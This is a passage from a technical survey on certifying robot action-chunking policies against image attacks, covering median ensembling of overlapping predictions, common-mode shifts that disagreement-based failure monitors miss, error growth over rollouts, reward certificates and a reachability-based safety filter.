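Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz bounds allow every image to be disturbed slightly. The median's guarantee holds only if the number of corrupted predictions is limited, but it allows a corrupted image to be completely different from the real one. Masks rely on a similar limit, applied to regions of the image instead of to time.

The limit on the number of corrupted queries is realistic only for brief disturbances. With seven predictions for each step and a query every two steps, the median tolerates three corrupted queries. At 25 commands a second, three consecutive queries span about a quarter of a second. Glare that lasts half a second would corrupt about six of the seven predictions.

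The two kinds of guarantee can be combined. Rousseeuw notes that if no value moves by more than δ, the median moves by at most δ. Suppose another certificate guarantees that slight image noise moves each value in a chunk by at most 0.05, and two of the seven images are also blank. The median then stays within the range of the noise-free predictions from the other five images, widened by 0.05 on each side.

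#### The tolerance depends on the moment

In the earlier certificates, an engineer could choose or compute the tolerance τ, but here the tolerance is the spread of the clean predictions. In the example, these run from 0.10 to 0.13, a spread of 1.5 millimetres of hand movement. If the policy has just changed its plan, though, some clean predictions may be near −0.5 and others near +0.5, and the guarantee then allows any value in between.

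The robot can't measure this spread, because it doesn't know which predictions are clean. But if the engineer assumes a maximum number of corrupted predictions, the robot can compute limits on the uncorrupted median. Changing two of seven values moves the median by at most two places in the sorted list, so the uncorrupted median lies between the second and sixth observed values. In the example these are 0.11 and 5, which are too far apart to be useful. If the two bad values were 0.12 and 0.14 instead, the limits would be 0.11 and 0.13. An attacker can therefore make the limits uselessly wide, but can't make them exclude the uncorrupted median as long as the assumed maximum holds. Jiang's method doesn't include this check, which would take almost no computation.

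### Tests in simulation

Jiang compared the median with the usual weighted mean on diffusion policies for four simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can into a bin, seating a nut on a peg, and pushing a T-shaped block into position. The attack disturbed several queries in a row, left the next ones clean, and repeated this cycle throughout the rollout. It could change each pixel value by at most 0.03. Jiang used the same starting positions and attack schedule for both methods.

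The table shows some of the 25 combinations of task, policy and attack. The last two columns are the shares of successful rollouts.

| Task | Steps between queries | Predictions per step | Corrupted queries per cycle | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 1 | 15 | 8 of 15 | 0.120 | 0.360 |
| Can | 2 | 7 or 8 | 3 of 7 | 0.335 | 0.675 |
| Can | 2 | 7 or 8 | 4 of 7 | 0.220 | 0.300 |
| Can | 3 | 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.300 | 0.580 |
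| Can | 4 | 3 or 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.320 | 0.560 |
| Nut | 2 | 7 or 8 | 4 of 7 | 0.410 | 0.600 |
| Nut | 2 | 7 or 8 | 5 of 7 | 0.380 | 0.380 |

The median did at least as well as the mean in all 25 combinations and significantly better in 15, after correction for multiple comparisons. The second row has the largest gain and comes from 200 pairs of rollouts. Only the median succeeded in 78 of these pairs, and only the mean in 10. Most other combinations had just 50 pairs, and repeating one of them with the same starting positions changed its result by 0.08, so the small differences are weak evidence.

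Without an attack, the median did not reduce performance in most configurations. Its largest loss was 0.04 and its largest gain was 0.07, and neither was statistically significant.

Another test on the can task corrupted two of every seven queries and compared several ways of combining the same predictions. Using only the latest prediction gave a success rate of 0.48. The weighted and unweighted means both gave 0.60, and the median gave 0.88. The gain therefore comes from using the median, not from the weighting.

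As with noisy copies, the median's weakness is that it can combine coordinates from different predictions. The executed action matched one of the predictions in only 0.03% of the corrupted time steps, though it was usually close to one of them, at 13% of the average distance between predictions. A medoid, which is the prediction closest to all the others, avoids such mixtures. Two versions scored 0.94 and 0.96, but larger tests didn't show a clear difference from the median. The proof by ranks also doesn't cover medoids for whole actions.

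#### Inside and outside the guarantee

Jiang also recorded how often the executed action left the range of the clean predictions. Across the 53,704 time steps in which at least one prediction but fewer than half were corrupted, the median never left the range, while the mean left it in 81% to 93% of steps, depending on the task and the attack. The proof guarantees the median's result, so that result mainly confirms that the code is correct. The mean's result is more informative because it shows how often the usual method leaves the range under attack.

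If exactly half of the predictions are corrupted, the median is, in the worst case, the average of one clean and one corrupted value. For example, if the largest of four clean values is 0.13 and four corrupted values are all 5, the median is 2.57. In the tests, the median fell outside the clean range in 71% to 84% of these cases, typically by 0.24 to 0.87 times the width of the range. The mean typically fell outside by about twice the width. When more than half of the predictions were corrupted, the median fell outside by 2.4 to 15.3 widths and the mean by 4.4 to 42.4.

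Ties are common because the number of predictions alternates between seven and eight. With three of every seven queries corrupted in a repeating cycle, any seven consecutive queries include exactly three corrupted ones. Eight consecutive queries include four, which is a tie, if the first is corrupted, because the eighth is at the same point in the cycle. By this count, about a fifth of the time steps in the second row of the table had no guarantee.

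The median can still help when more than half of the predictions are corrupted, because it overshoots less than the mean. In the first row, 8 of 15 predictions were corrupted at nearly every step, and the success rate tripled.

Conversely, the robot can fail even when the guarantee applies. In the fourth row, two of five predictions were corrupted, so the guarantee applied at all but the first few steps of a rollout. The robot still failed 42% of the time using the median.

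#### Stronger attacks, blank images and a second policy

Giving the attacker ten times as much computation hardly changed the median's benefit. With two of seven queries corrupted on the can task, the median recovered 82% of the lost success against the weakest attack, 75% against the middle one and 78% against the strongest. The fine-tuned encoder's benefit had mostly disappeared under a stronger patch, and in this test it recovered no significant share of the loss.

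Blank camera images produce corrupted predictions without any attacker, for example when a camera driver fills a late frame with zeros. With two of every seven queries blank, the mean's success rate on the can task fell from 1.00 to 0.51, while the median's was 0.69. With three blank, the mean succeeded at a rate of 0.12 and the median at 0.185, and with four, both failed every time. The median restored much less of the lost success here than under the attack. Jiang explains that a policy without a usable image often outputs a wrong action that still lies within the range of the clean predictions, where the median can't reject it.

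Other brief faults had little effect. A stale frame, motion blur, a moving obstruction or a frozen camera lowered the success rate by at most 0.08, even with the mean.

On a second kind of policy, ACT, the full attack reduced the success rate of both methods to zero. Against a weaker attack on two of seven queries, the mean succeeded in 1% of rollouts and the median in 59.5%. With three of seven corrupted, the mean succeeded in 0% and the median in 17.5%.

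All of these results come from simulation and from a single author. The faults were artificial, and the time between queries was constant within each rollout. On a real robot, this interval can vary with the computing time, which would change the number of predictions per step.

### When every prediction shifts together

The median is reliable only if some predictions are clean. A sticker on the table may be visible at every query, so it can shift all the predictions in the same direction. Corruption that adds the same amount b to every prediction of an action is called common-mode corruption.

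Adding 0.5 to seven clean predictions between 0.10 and 0.13 moves them to between 0.60 and 0.63. They agree with each other exactly as well as before, and their order is unchanged, so the median also rises by 0.5. The hand ends up 25 millimetres from where it should be.

Jiang states this as a theorem about any statistic S that doesn't change when all predictions shift equally:

$$S(a_1+b,\dots,a_M+b)=S(a_1,\dots,a_M)\quad\text{for every } b .$$

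Every statistic made from differences has the same value with and without common-mode corruption, however large the shift b is, because (aᵢ + b) − (aⱼ + b) = aᵢ − aⱼ, so an alarm based on such a statistic can't detect the shift.

A common shift b also leaves the difference between a prediction and the combined action unchanged if the combination rule is translation equivariant, because both move by b. The mean, the median and the medoid are all translation equivariant, so none of them removes the shift. If a corruption combines a common shift with individual errors, the median can reduce only the effect of the individual errors.

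Giving up equivariance isn't an obvious solution. If someone moves the cup 25 millimetres to the right, all new predictions should shift too, and the robot should follow them. The predictions alone don't show whether the cup moved or a sticker just made it look that way.

#### Monitors that look for disagreement

Several systems use overlapping chunks to warn that a robot is about to fail. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced STAC, which compares the distributions of possible actions in overlapping chunks and adds up the differences over a rollout. Two more recent monitors need only one chunk per query.

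*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) detects failures with a score called TIDE, the average squared difference between the new chunk and the averaged plan from the previous step. It sets the alarm threshold from ten successful rollouts. On six tasks with a real two-armed robot, TIDE caught 92% of the failed rollouts and raised a false alarm in 2% of the successful ones. The failures were ordinary ones, with no attack on the images.

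Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compute a score called ACC by dividing the average absolute difference between consecutive chunks by how far the hand moves during the overlap. A one-centimetre mismatch therefore counts for more when the hand moves slowly. ACC is also unaffected by a common shift that stays roughly constant over the overlap, but a shift that varies from step to step can change the range of movement and therefore the score.

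Jiang reimplemented the two monitors, TIDE and ACC, and set their thresholds by the published rules, using 500 clean rollouts. A fixed patch lowered the policy's success rate on the can task to 0.04, but TIDE never raised an alarm and ACC raised one in only 2% of rollouts.

The theorem only partly explains why the scores stayed below the thresholds. The attacked rollout still scored higher in 85% to 96% of random pairs of one attacked and one clean rollout. If the patch had shifted all the predictions by exactly the same amount, it would not have directly changed the scores. So the patch shifts the predictions by only approximately the same amount, and the remaining disagreement was too small to push the scores over the thresholds.

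Lowering the thresholds would catch more attacks but cause more false alarms. Chunks also disagree briefly during normal transitions between parts of a task. Zheng and colleagues tested lower thresholds on ordinary failures. When they let 5% of the scores from successful rollouts exceed the threshold instead of 0.1%, TIDE's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed and on successful rollouts, fell from 0.95 to 0.51, about the same as guessing.

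The patch also removed the median's advantage over the mean. With the published version, 19% of rollouts succeeded under either method, and only three of 200 pairs had different outcomes. The guarantee doesn't apply when every image contains the patch, but the median had still helped in other tests with more than half of the predictions corrupted. That it didn't help here therefore supports the idea that the patch shifts all predictions almost equally.

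An attack that disturbed every query separately lowered success on the can task to zero, but both monitors raised an alarm in 98% of rollouts. On the nut task, success fell to 0.18, and TIDE raised an alarm in 30% of rollouts and ACC in 92%. The errors mostly pointed in similar directions but differed in size, so the predictions still did not match.

#### References outside the chunks

The theorem doesn't cover a monitor that compares the predictions with something else. The full detector of Seligmann and colleagues also measures how far the policy's internal features are from those in its training data. *ActProbe* (2026) combines the disagreement between chunks with the size of the actions, which a common shift can change. Either might detect a fixed patch, but Jiang tested only TIDE and ACC. Masks could also help, because at least one hides the patch.

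### Policies without overlapping predictions

The median is useful only if the robot keeps several predictions of each action and can combine them without harming normal performance. The original OpenVLA outputs one action per query and OpenVLA-OFT executes each chunk in full, so neither has several predictions to combine. According to Jiang, π0 executes 16 or 25 of the 50 actions in each chunk and discards the rest, because its developers found that temporal ensembling hurt performance.

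Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, warns that smoothing the differences between chunks may not produce valid actions. It reports "disastrous consequences" when it tried temporal ensembling on a robot that kept moving while the policy was computing. Taking the median could presumably cause similar problems when the chunks follow different plans.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) offers an alternative for such policies. Its method keeps the actions that the robot will execute while the policy computes a new chunk, and generates the rest of that chunk to fit them. The robot then follows one chunk at a time, so the argument about counting corrupted predictions doesn't apply.

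*Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) keeps the overlapping predictions and uses a trained network to score them. The robot executes the one with the highest score, which avoids mixing plans. But a corrupted prediction could get the highest score even if all the others are clean, so the method has no guarantee like the median's.

The arm in the running example has chunks of eight actions and executes four before the next query, so each step has only two predictions. The median of two numbers is their mean, so it gives no protection. If the arm queried the policy every two steps, it would have four predictions per step and could tolerate corruption in one of them, but each query would then have to finish in 0.08 seconds instead of 0.16.

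## Do bounded actions keep the robot's behaviour bounded?

The median keeps each executed action within the range of the clean predictions, and the other certificates keep it within a tolerance. But an operator cares about the whole rollout, in which each action changes the next camera image.

A certificate covers only disturbed versions of one observation. If a disturbance slightly changes the robot's action, its hand ends up in a slightly different place. The next image then differs from the one in the undisturbed rollout, even if the attacker does nothing more, and the earlier certificate doesn't cover it. CertVLA computes a new certificate at every query, but this doesn't solve the problem, because each certificate applies only to the state the robot has already reached.

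### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

A system with one number as its state is enough to show the problem:

$$x(t+1)=a\,x(t)+u(t).$$

Here x is the position, u is the action, and a determines how much of the current state carries over to the next step. Suppose that a certificate limits the error w(t) in each action to 0.01. The deviation e from the undisturbed rollout starts at zero and follows e(t+1) = a e(t) + w(t). After 100 steps, its size is:

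| a | Same error at every step | Errors of alternating sign | One error, at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.005 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 (never above 0.01) | 0.01 |
| 1.05 | 26 | 0.64 | 1.25 |

The tolerance is the same in every case, so the differences come only from the system's stability and the pattern of errors over time. If x is the hand height from the earlier examples, each error is half a millimetre. For a = 1, errors that all have the same sign move the hand 50 millimetres, while errors that alternate in sign never move it more than half a millimetre.

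The policy itself affects a. For an arm that receives relative movements, a = 1 if nothing corrects its errors. If the policy observes the deviation and corrects a tenth of it at each step, a falls to 0.9 and the drift falls from 50 to 5 millimetres.

A policy that hardly reacts to its input gets an excellent certificate, but it also hardly corrects its own errors. A system with a = 1.05 needs a correction of more than 5% of the deviation per step to become stable, so a policy with a Lipschitz bound below 0.05 cannot stabilise it. This may be why the pendulum policy got worse when its Lipschitz bound fell from 4 to 3.

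### An attacker who stays within the clean range

Jiang tested the effect of an attack's pattern over time in two simulated robot tasks. The robot executed the median of its overlapping predictions, and the attacker could set the corrupted predictions to any value without having to find an image that produces them. One attack moved the median as far as possible at each time step separately, and the other pushed it in a consistent direction over time. Both attacks stayed within the range of the clean predictions, so the executed actions met the median's guarantee.

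| Task | Corrupted queries per seven | Success, step by step | Success, consistent push | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 2 | 0.975 | 0.960 | 0.51 |
| Can | 3 | 0.955 | 0.880 | 0.006 |
| Nut | 3 | 0.835 | 0.650 | 0.00001 |
| Nut | 4 | 0.840 | 0.760 | 0.036 |

Each row compares 200 pairs of rollouts with the same starting positions. The consistent push did more damage in all four rows, and in the two middle rows the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The last row is hard to interpret because, when four of every seven queries are corrupted, the clean predictions are almost never in the majority, so the guarantee hardly ever applies.

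Jiang's conclusion that neither attack makes the task fail seems generous for the nut task, where the consistent push reduced the success rate by a third, from 0.98 without an attack. The step-by-step attack, which Jiang describes as the worst case within the guarantee, is the worst case only for a single action. An attacker who chose the direction for its effect on the task might do more damage than either version. In the main tests of the median, the image attack optimised each query independently, so those success rates don't show the effect of a deliberate drift.

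### Guarantees from assumptions about the robot

One way to get from actions to behaviour is to assume limits on how the robot and its surroundings respond. Suppose that the next state changes by at most L_s per unit of change in the state and by at most L_u per unit of change in the action, and that the policy has a Lipschitz bound γ with respect to the state. With an action tolerance of τ,

$$e(t+1)\le (L_s+L_u\gamma)\,e(t)+L_u\tau .$$

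Like the bound for diffusion policies, this one is often far too large, because a Lipschitz constant ignores the direction of the reaction. For the arm that corrects a tenth of its deviation, L_s = L_u = 1 and γ = 0.1. The true growth factor is 0.9, but the formula uses 1.1. After 100 steps with τ = 0.01, the bound is 1,378, while the actual deviation is at most 0.1. A proof of stability would give the right answer, but it requires a model of the robot and its surroundings. For a policy that reads camera images, the model must also cover how the image changes as the robot moves.

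#### Error growth with action chunks

Lazzati and colleagues analysed the same kind of growth for imitation errors. They assume deterministic dynamics and set all the Lipschitz constants to 1, so the growth factor per step is 2. They prove that, in at least one environment, a policy that outputs one action at a time loses reward on the order of 2^H ε over H steps, where ε is the average difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. For H = 100, 2^H is about 10³⁰.

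When a policy outputs actions in chunks of k, every action in a chunk depends on the state at the start of the chunk. If the deviation at the start is e, each of the k actions adds at most e + ε, so the deviation at the end is at most (k + 1)e + kε. Over H steps, the loss is at most on the order of (k + 1)^{H/k} ε. For H = 100, the factor (k + 1)^{H/k} is about 26 billion with chunks of 10 and about 4 million with chunks of 20. A policy that outputs single actions from an image k steps old has the same bound. Lazzati and colleagues explain that the older state has had less time to accumulate error.

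Four million times an error of 0.01 is 40,000, which is still too large a bound to guarantee anything. The error grows much more slowly if the actions are absolute positions, because the next state is then roughly the commanded one, whatever came before. For that case, Lazzati and colleagues give rates of H² ε for single actions and H² ε/k for chunks, where H is the number of steps and k is the chunk length. With 100 steps and chunks of 10, these are 10,000ε and 1,000ε. They also report that the dynamics are smooth in many robot-control settings. Contact looks like the main exception, since a tiny change in grip can make a cup slip.

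The same recursion would apply to an attack if ε were the tolerance of an action certificate. Chunks make the policy react less often, which reduces error growth when its reactions amplify errors but increases it when they correct errors. In the system with a = 1.05, a chunk of 16 actions that are all off by 0.01 moves the state by 0.24 before the policy sees a new image.

#### A bound on lost reward

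The theorem that Wu and colleagues prove for Lipschitz-bounded policies goes directly from the size of the disturbance to the reward. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and R_max, and let the discount factor β give a reward t steps ahead the weight β^t. For a policy with fixed outputs and a small enough disturbance of size ε,

$$\text{lost reward}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\beta}\left(L_r+\frac{\beta R_{\max}}{1-\beta}\,L_P\right)L_\pi\,\varepsilon .$$

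L_r, L_P and L_π limit how strongly the reward, the environment and the policy respond to changes in their inputs. With β = 0.99 and R_max = L_r = L_P = 1, the bound on lost reward is 10,000 times L_π ε, the most the disturbance can change an action. The total reward can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if that change is less than 0.01. At the target bound for the tested Humanoid policy, an action could change by 0.15, which would put the bound on lost reward at 1,500.

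The assumption about the environment is also very strong. L_P measures the change in the next state by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the environment is deterministic, as physics simulators usually are, two different next states have a total variation distance of 1 however close they are, so no finite L_P exists. Wu and colleagues avoid total variation for the outputs of deterministic policies for this reason, but keep it for the environment. If the robot's movements are noisy, the bound gets worse as they become more precise. When the noise in each movement has a standard deviation of 0.01, L_P is about 40, and the action may change by at most 0.00025 before the bound is useless.

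### Certifying the reward instead of the actions

Another approach is to treat the whole rollout as a black box and certify its result. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add Gaussian noise to every observation and let the policy act on that single noisy copy. The attacker has one budget B for the whole rollout, so the disturbances δ_t must satisfy

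$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2}\le B .$$

The Gaussian bound doesn't carry over automatically, because the attacker can adapt. For example, it might disturb the second observation only if the noise in the first one happened to push the robot in a bad direction. The disturbance then depends on earlier noise, and the attacked observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution. Kumar and colleagues prove that this freedom doesn't make the worst case any worse. Over all policies and environments, the most damaging attacker spends the entire budget on one coordinate of the first observation. If a noisy rollout succeeds with probability p without an attack, then under any attack within the budget

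$$P(\text{success})\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is the formula from the label certificate, applied to whether the rollout succeeded. It needs no tolerance, distance between chunks or model of the dynamics, so it would also apply to a policy that outputs action chunks. For rewards with many possible values, the method applies the formula to the probability of exceeding each value and adds up the results to bound the mean.

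Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two classic control problems and two video games, using 10,000 rollouts for each certificate. One of the four, Mountain Car, has a continuous action, which is the acceleration of a car that has to climb a hill. On Pong and on Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, the guaranteed reward of the smoothed policy was higher than the measured reward of an undefended policy under attack. But the Pong game ended after one point, or roughly 100 steps, and they acknowledge that the certificates don't scale to the full game.

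An attacker who disturbs T observations by ε each needs a budget of only ε√T, which is one reason longer tasks are harder. In the arm's example with σ = 0.25, a disturbance of 0.125 in each of 20 images takes a budget of 0.56, or 2.2σ. Against that disturbance, a policy that succeeds in 95% of noisy rollouts is guaranteed to succeed in only 28%.

#### Using the distribution of rewards

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) measures how far an attack can shift the distribution of whole rollouts, using an f-divergence, one of a family of distances between probability distributions. It then finds the lowest mean reward among all distributions within the allowed distance. This is a convex optimisation problem with two unknowns, which takes a fraction of a second to solve once the rewards have been sampled.

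By using different divergences, the method can also handle disturbances with a limited sum of absolute changes and attacks that replace a limited number of actions. For attacks that replace actions, the smoothed policy deliberately takes its worst action with some probability, which seems hard to justify on a physical robot.

For l2 disturbances, the bounds were higher than those of policy smoothing, especially in the game Freeway, but the gap shrank as the noise grew. Mu and colleagues argue that policy smoothing loses information because it divides the rewards at a limited number of thresholds. If the exact distribution of rewards is known, policy smoothing's bound can't be improved, because it is exact for an environment in which the reward rises steadily with one coordinate of the first noisy observation. Any real gain therefore probably comes from how the two methods handle a finite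 number of thresholds and rollouts.

#### Training for a larger certificate

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, report that the certified reward rapidly drops to zero as the radius grows. The formula shows how quickly this happens, and how much better training could help:

| Success with noise, no attack | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 9% |
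| 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |

More noise makes B/σ smaller but usually lowers the success rate at the start. CAMP trains the policy to perform better under a given amount of noise. The policy scores every available action and takes the one with the highest score, and CAMP widens the gap between the top two scores. A separately trained reference network keeps the scores from becoming unrealistic.

CAMP doubled the certified reward in one version of Cartpole compared with ordinary training under noise. It also helped in a driving simulation, but the gains were smaller in three games with image observations. Training took about twice as long in most environments, for example 29.8 GPU hours instead of 14.6 for Freeway.

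CAMP works only for discrete actions, because it relies on a gap between the best and second-best actions, and continuous actions have no second-best. S-PPO, which trains walking robots with median-smoothed torques, is closer to what a robot arm would need, but it certifies torques, not reward.

### Are action certificates still useful?

Kumar and colleagues argue against certifying every action. If the check fails at a single step, the guarantee for the whole rollout is lost. Many actions also hardly matter. In Pong, it makes little difference where the paddle moves while the ball is flying away, but an action certificate gives this moment the same weight as any other. An attacker with a budget for the whole rollout can save it for the moments that do matter, which a fixed limit per step doesn't describe. A reward certificate also includes the effects of feedback, because every sampled rollout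 contains them.

A reward certificate bounds an average over many rollouts, so a robot can't use it to decide whether to execute the chunk it has just computed. The engineer must also collect the rollouts in the environment where the robot will work. If each one takes 30 seconds, 10,000 of them take 83 hours on a real arm. Far fewer are enough for a task that simply succeeds or fails. If 100 out of 100 rollouts succeed, the probability of success p is at least 97% with 95% confidence. But if the table, the lighting or the task changes, the engineer has to collect new rollouts. An action certificate, by contrast, depends only on the policy and the image.

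The reward also has to include everything the operator cares about. If the reward depends only on whether the cup is delivered, a robot that delivers it but hits someone on the way counts as a success. Like other smoothing certificates, a reward certificate doesn't cover printed patches.

When each image has its own limit, action certificates can even give a stronger guarantee than the reward certificate. Suppose again that a rollout has 20 queries, and that at every state, including those the robot reaches under attack, a noisy action is acceptable with probability 99.74%. Without an attack, all 20 actions are acceptable in 95% of rollouts. A disturbance of half a σ lowers the probability per action to 98.9% at worst, so all 20 are still acceptable in at least 81% of rollouts. The reward certificate guaranteed 28% for a policy with the same clean success. But the 81% requires knowing the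 probability at states nobody has visited yet, and it counts as task success only if acceptable actions always complete the task. This last condition is similar to dual-mask rollout correctness, the untestable assumption behind CertVLA's success guarantee.

For a short task in a good simulator, the reward certificate therefore seems preferable, because it replaces both assumptions with measurements. An action certificate is more useful when an engineer has already proved that the robot's control loop is stable, because the tolerance provides the limit on the error at each step that the proof requires. In the system with a = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.01 keeps the deviation below 0.1 for any number of steps.

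### Checking each chunk before the robot moves

An engineer can also check each action the policy outputs instead of proving anything about the policy. In the unstable system with a = 1.05, suppose that x must stay between −1 and +1. A filter lets the policy's action through if the next state stays in this range and otherwise replaces it with a safe action. A safe action always exists, because an action of at most 0.05 in size can keep x in range from any allowed state. The policy can then make errors of any size without pushing x past the limit.

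Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built such a filter for robots that work next to people. It handles each action chunk as follows:

1. It converts the actions to be executed into a smooth path that respects the arm's limits on speed and acceleration.
2. Up to 1,000 times per second, it plans a short movement along this path followed by a full stop, also on the path.
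3. It computes all the space that the arm could occupy during this plan and all the space that the person could reach in the same time. This is called reachability analysis.
4. If the two don't overlap, the arm carries on. If they do, it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

The arm therefore always has a stopping manoeuvre that the filter has already checked. For tasks that need contact, such as taking a block from someone's hand, the filter instead limits the energy of a possible impact.

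The arm slows down on its intended path instead of swerving, so it stays in positions that resemble the training data. A common alternative, the control barrier function, pushes the arm away from obstacles, often into positions the policy can't recover from. The table shows success rates over 100 simulated rollouts per task with a moving obstacle.

| Method | Lift | Can | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
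| Smooth paths, filter off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Filter on, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Filter on, gentle contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

The filter itself barely reduced the number of successes, but successes on the nut task had fallen by more than half before the filter was turned on. Römer and colleagues attribute that drop mostly to small inaccuracies when their system converts hand positions into joint angles.

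The experiments on a real arm covered three tasks close to a person or a printed face, with 30 rollouts per condition. Average success was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. A state counted as unsafe if the arm could have hit the person too hard, even if it didn't. The arm was in an unsafe state 56% of the time without the filter and never with it.

The guarantee doesn't depend on where a chunk came from, so it also covers chunks that a policy outputs under attack, although Römer and colleagues didn't test any attacks. It requires measurements of the person's position with a known maximum error, limits on how fast the person can move, and an arm that follows its path closely. If the filter tracks people with the camera that the attacker has corrupted, the error in the person's measured position no longer has a known maximum.

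The filter also checks only for collisions with moving objects, and Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work. A patch could still make the arm drop the cup or put every block in the wrong box without violating the filter's limits.
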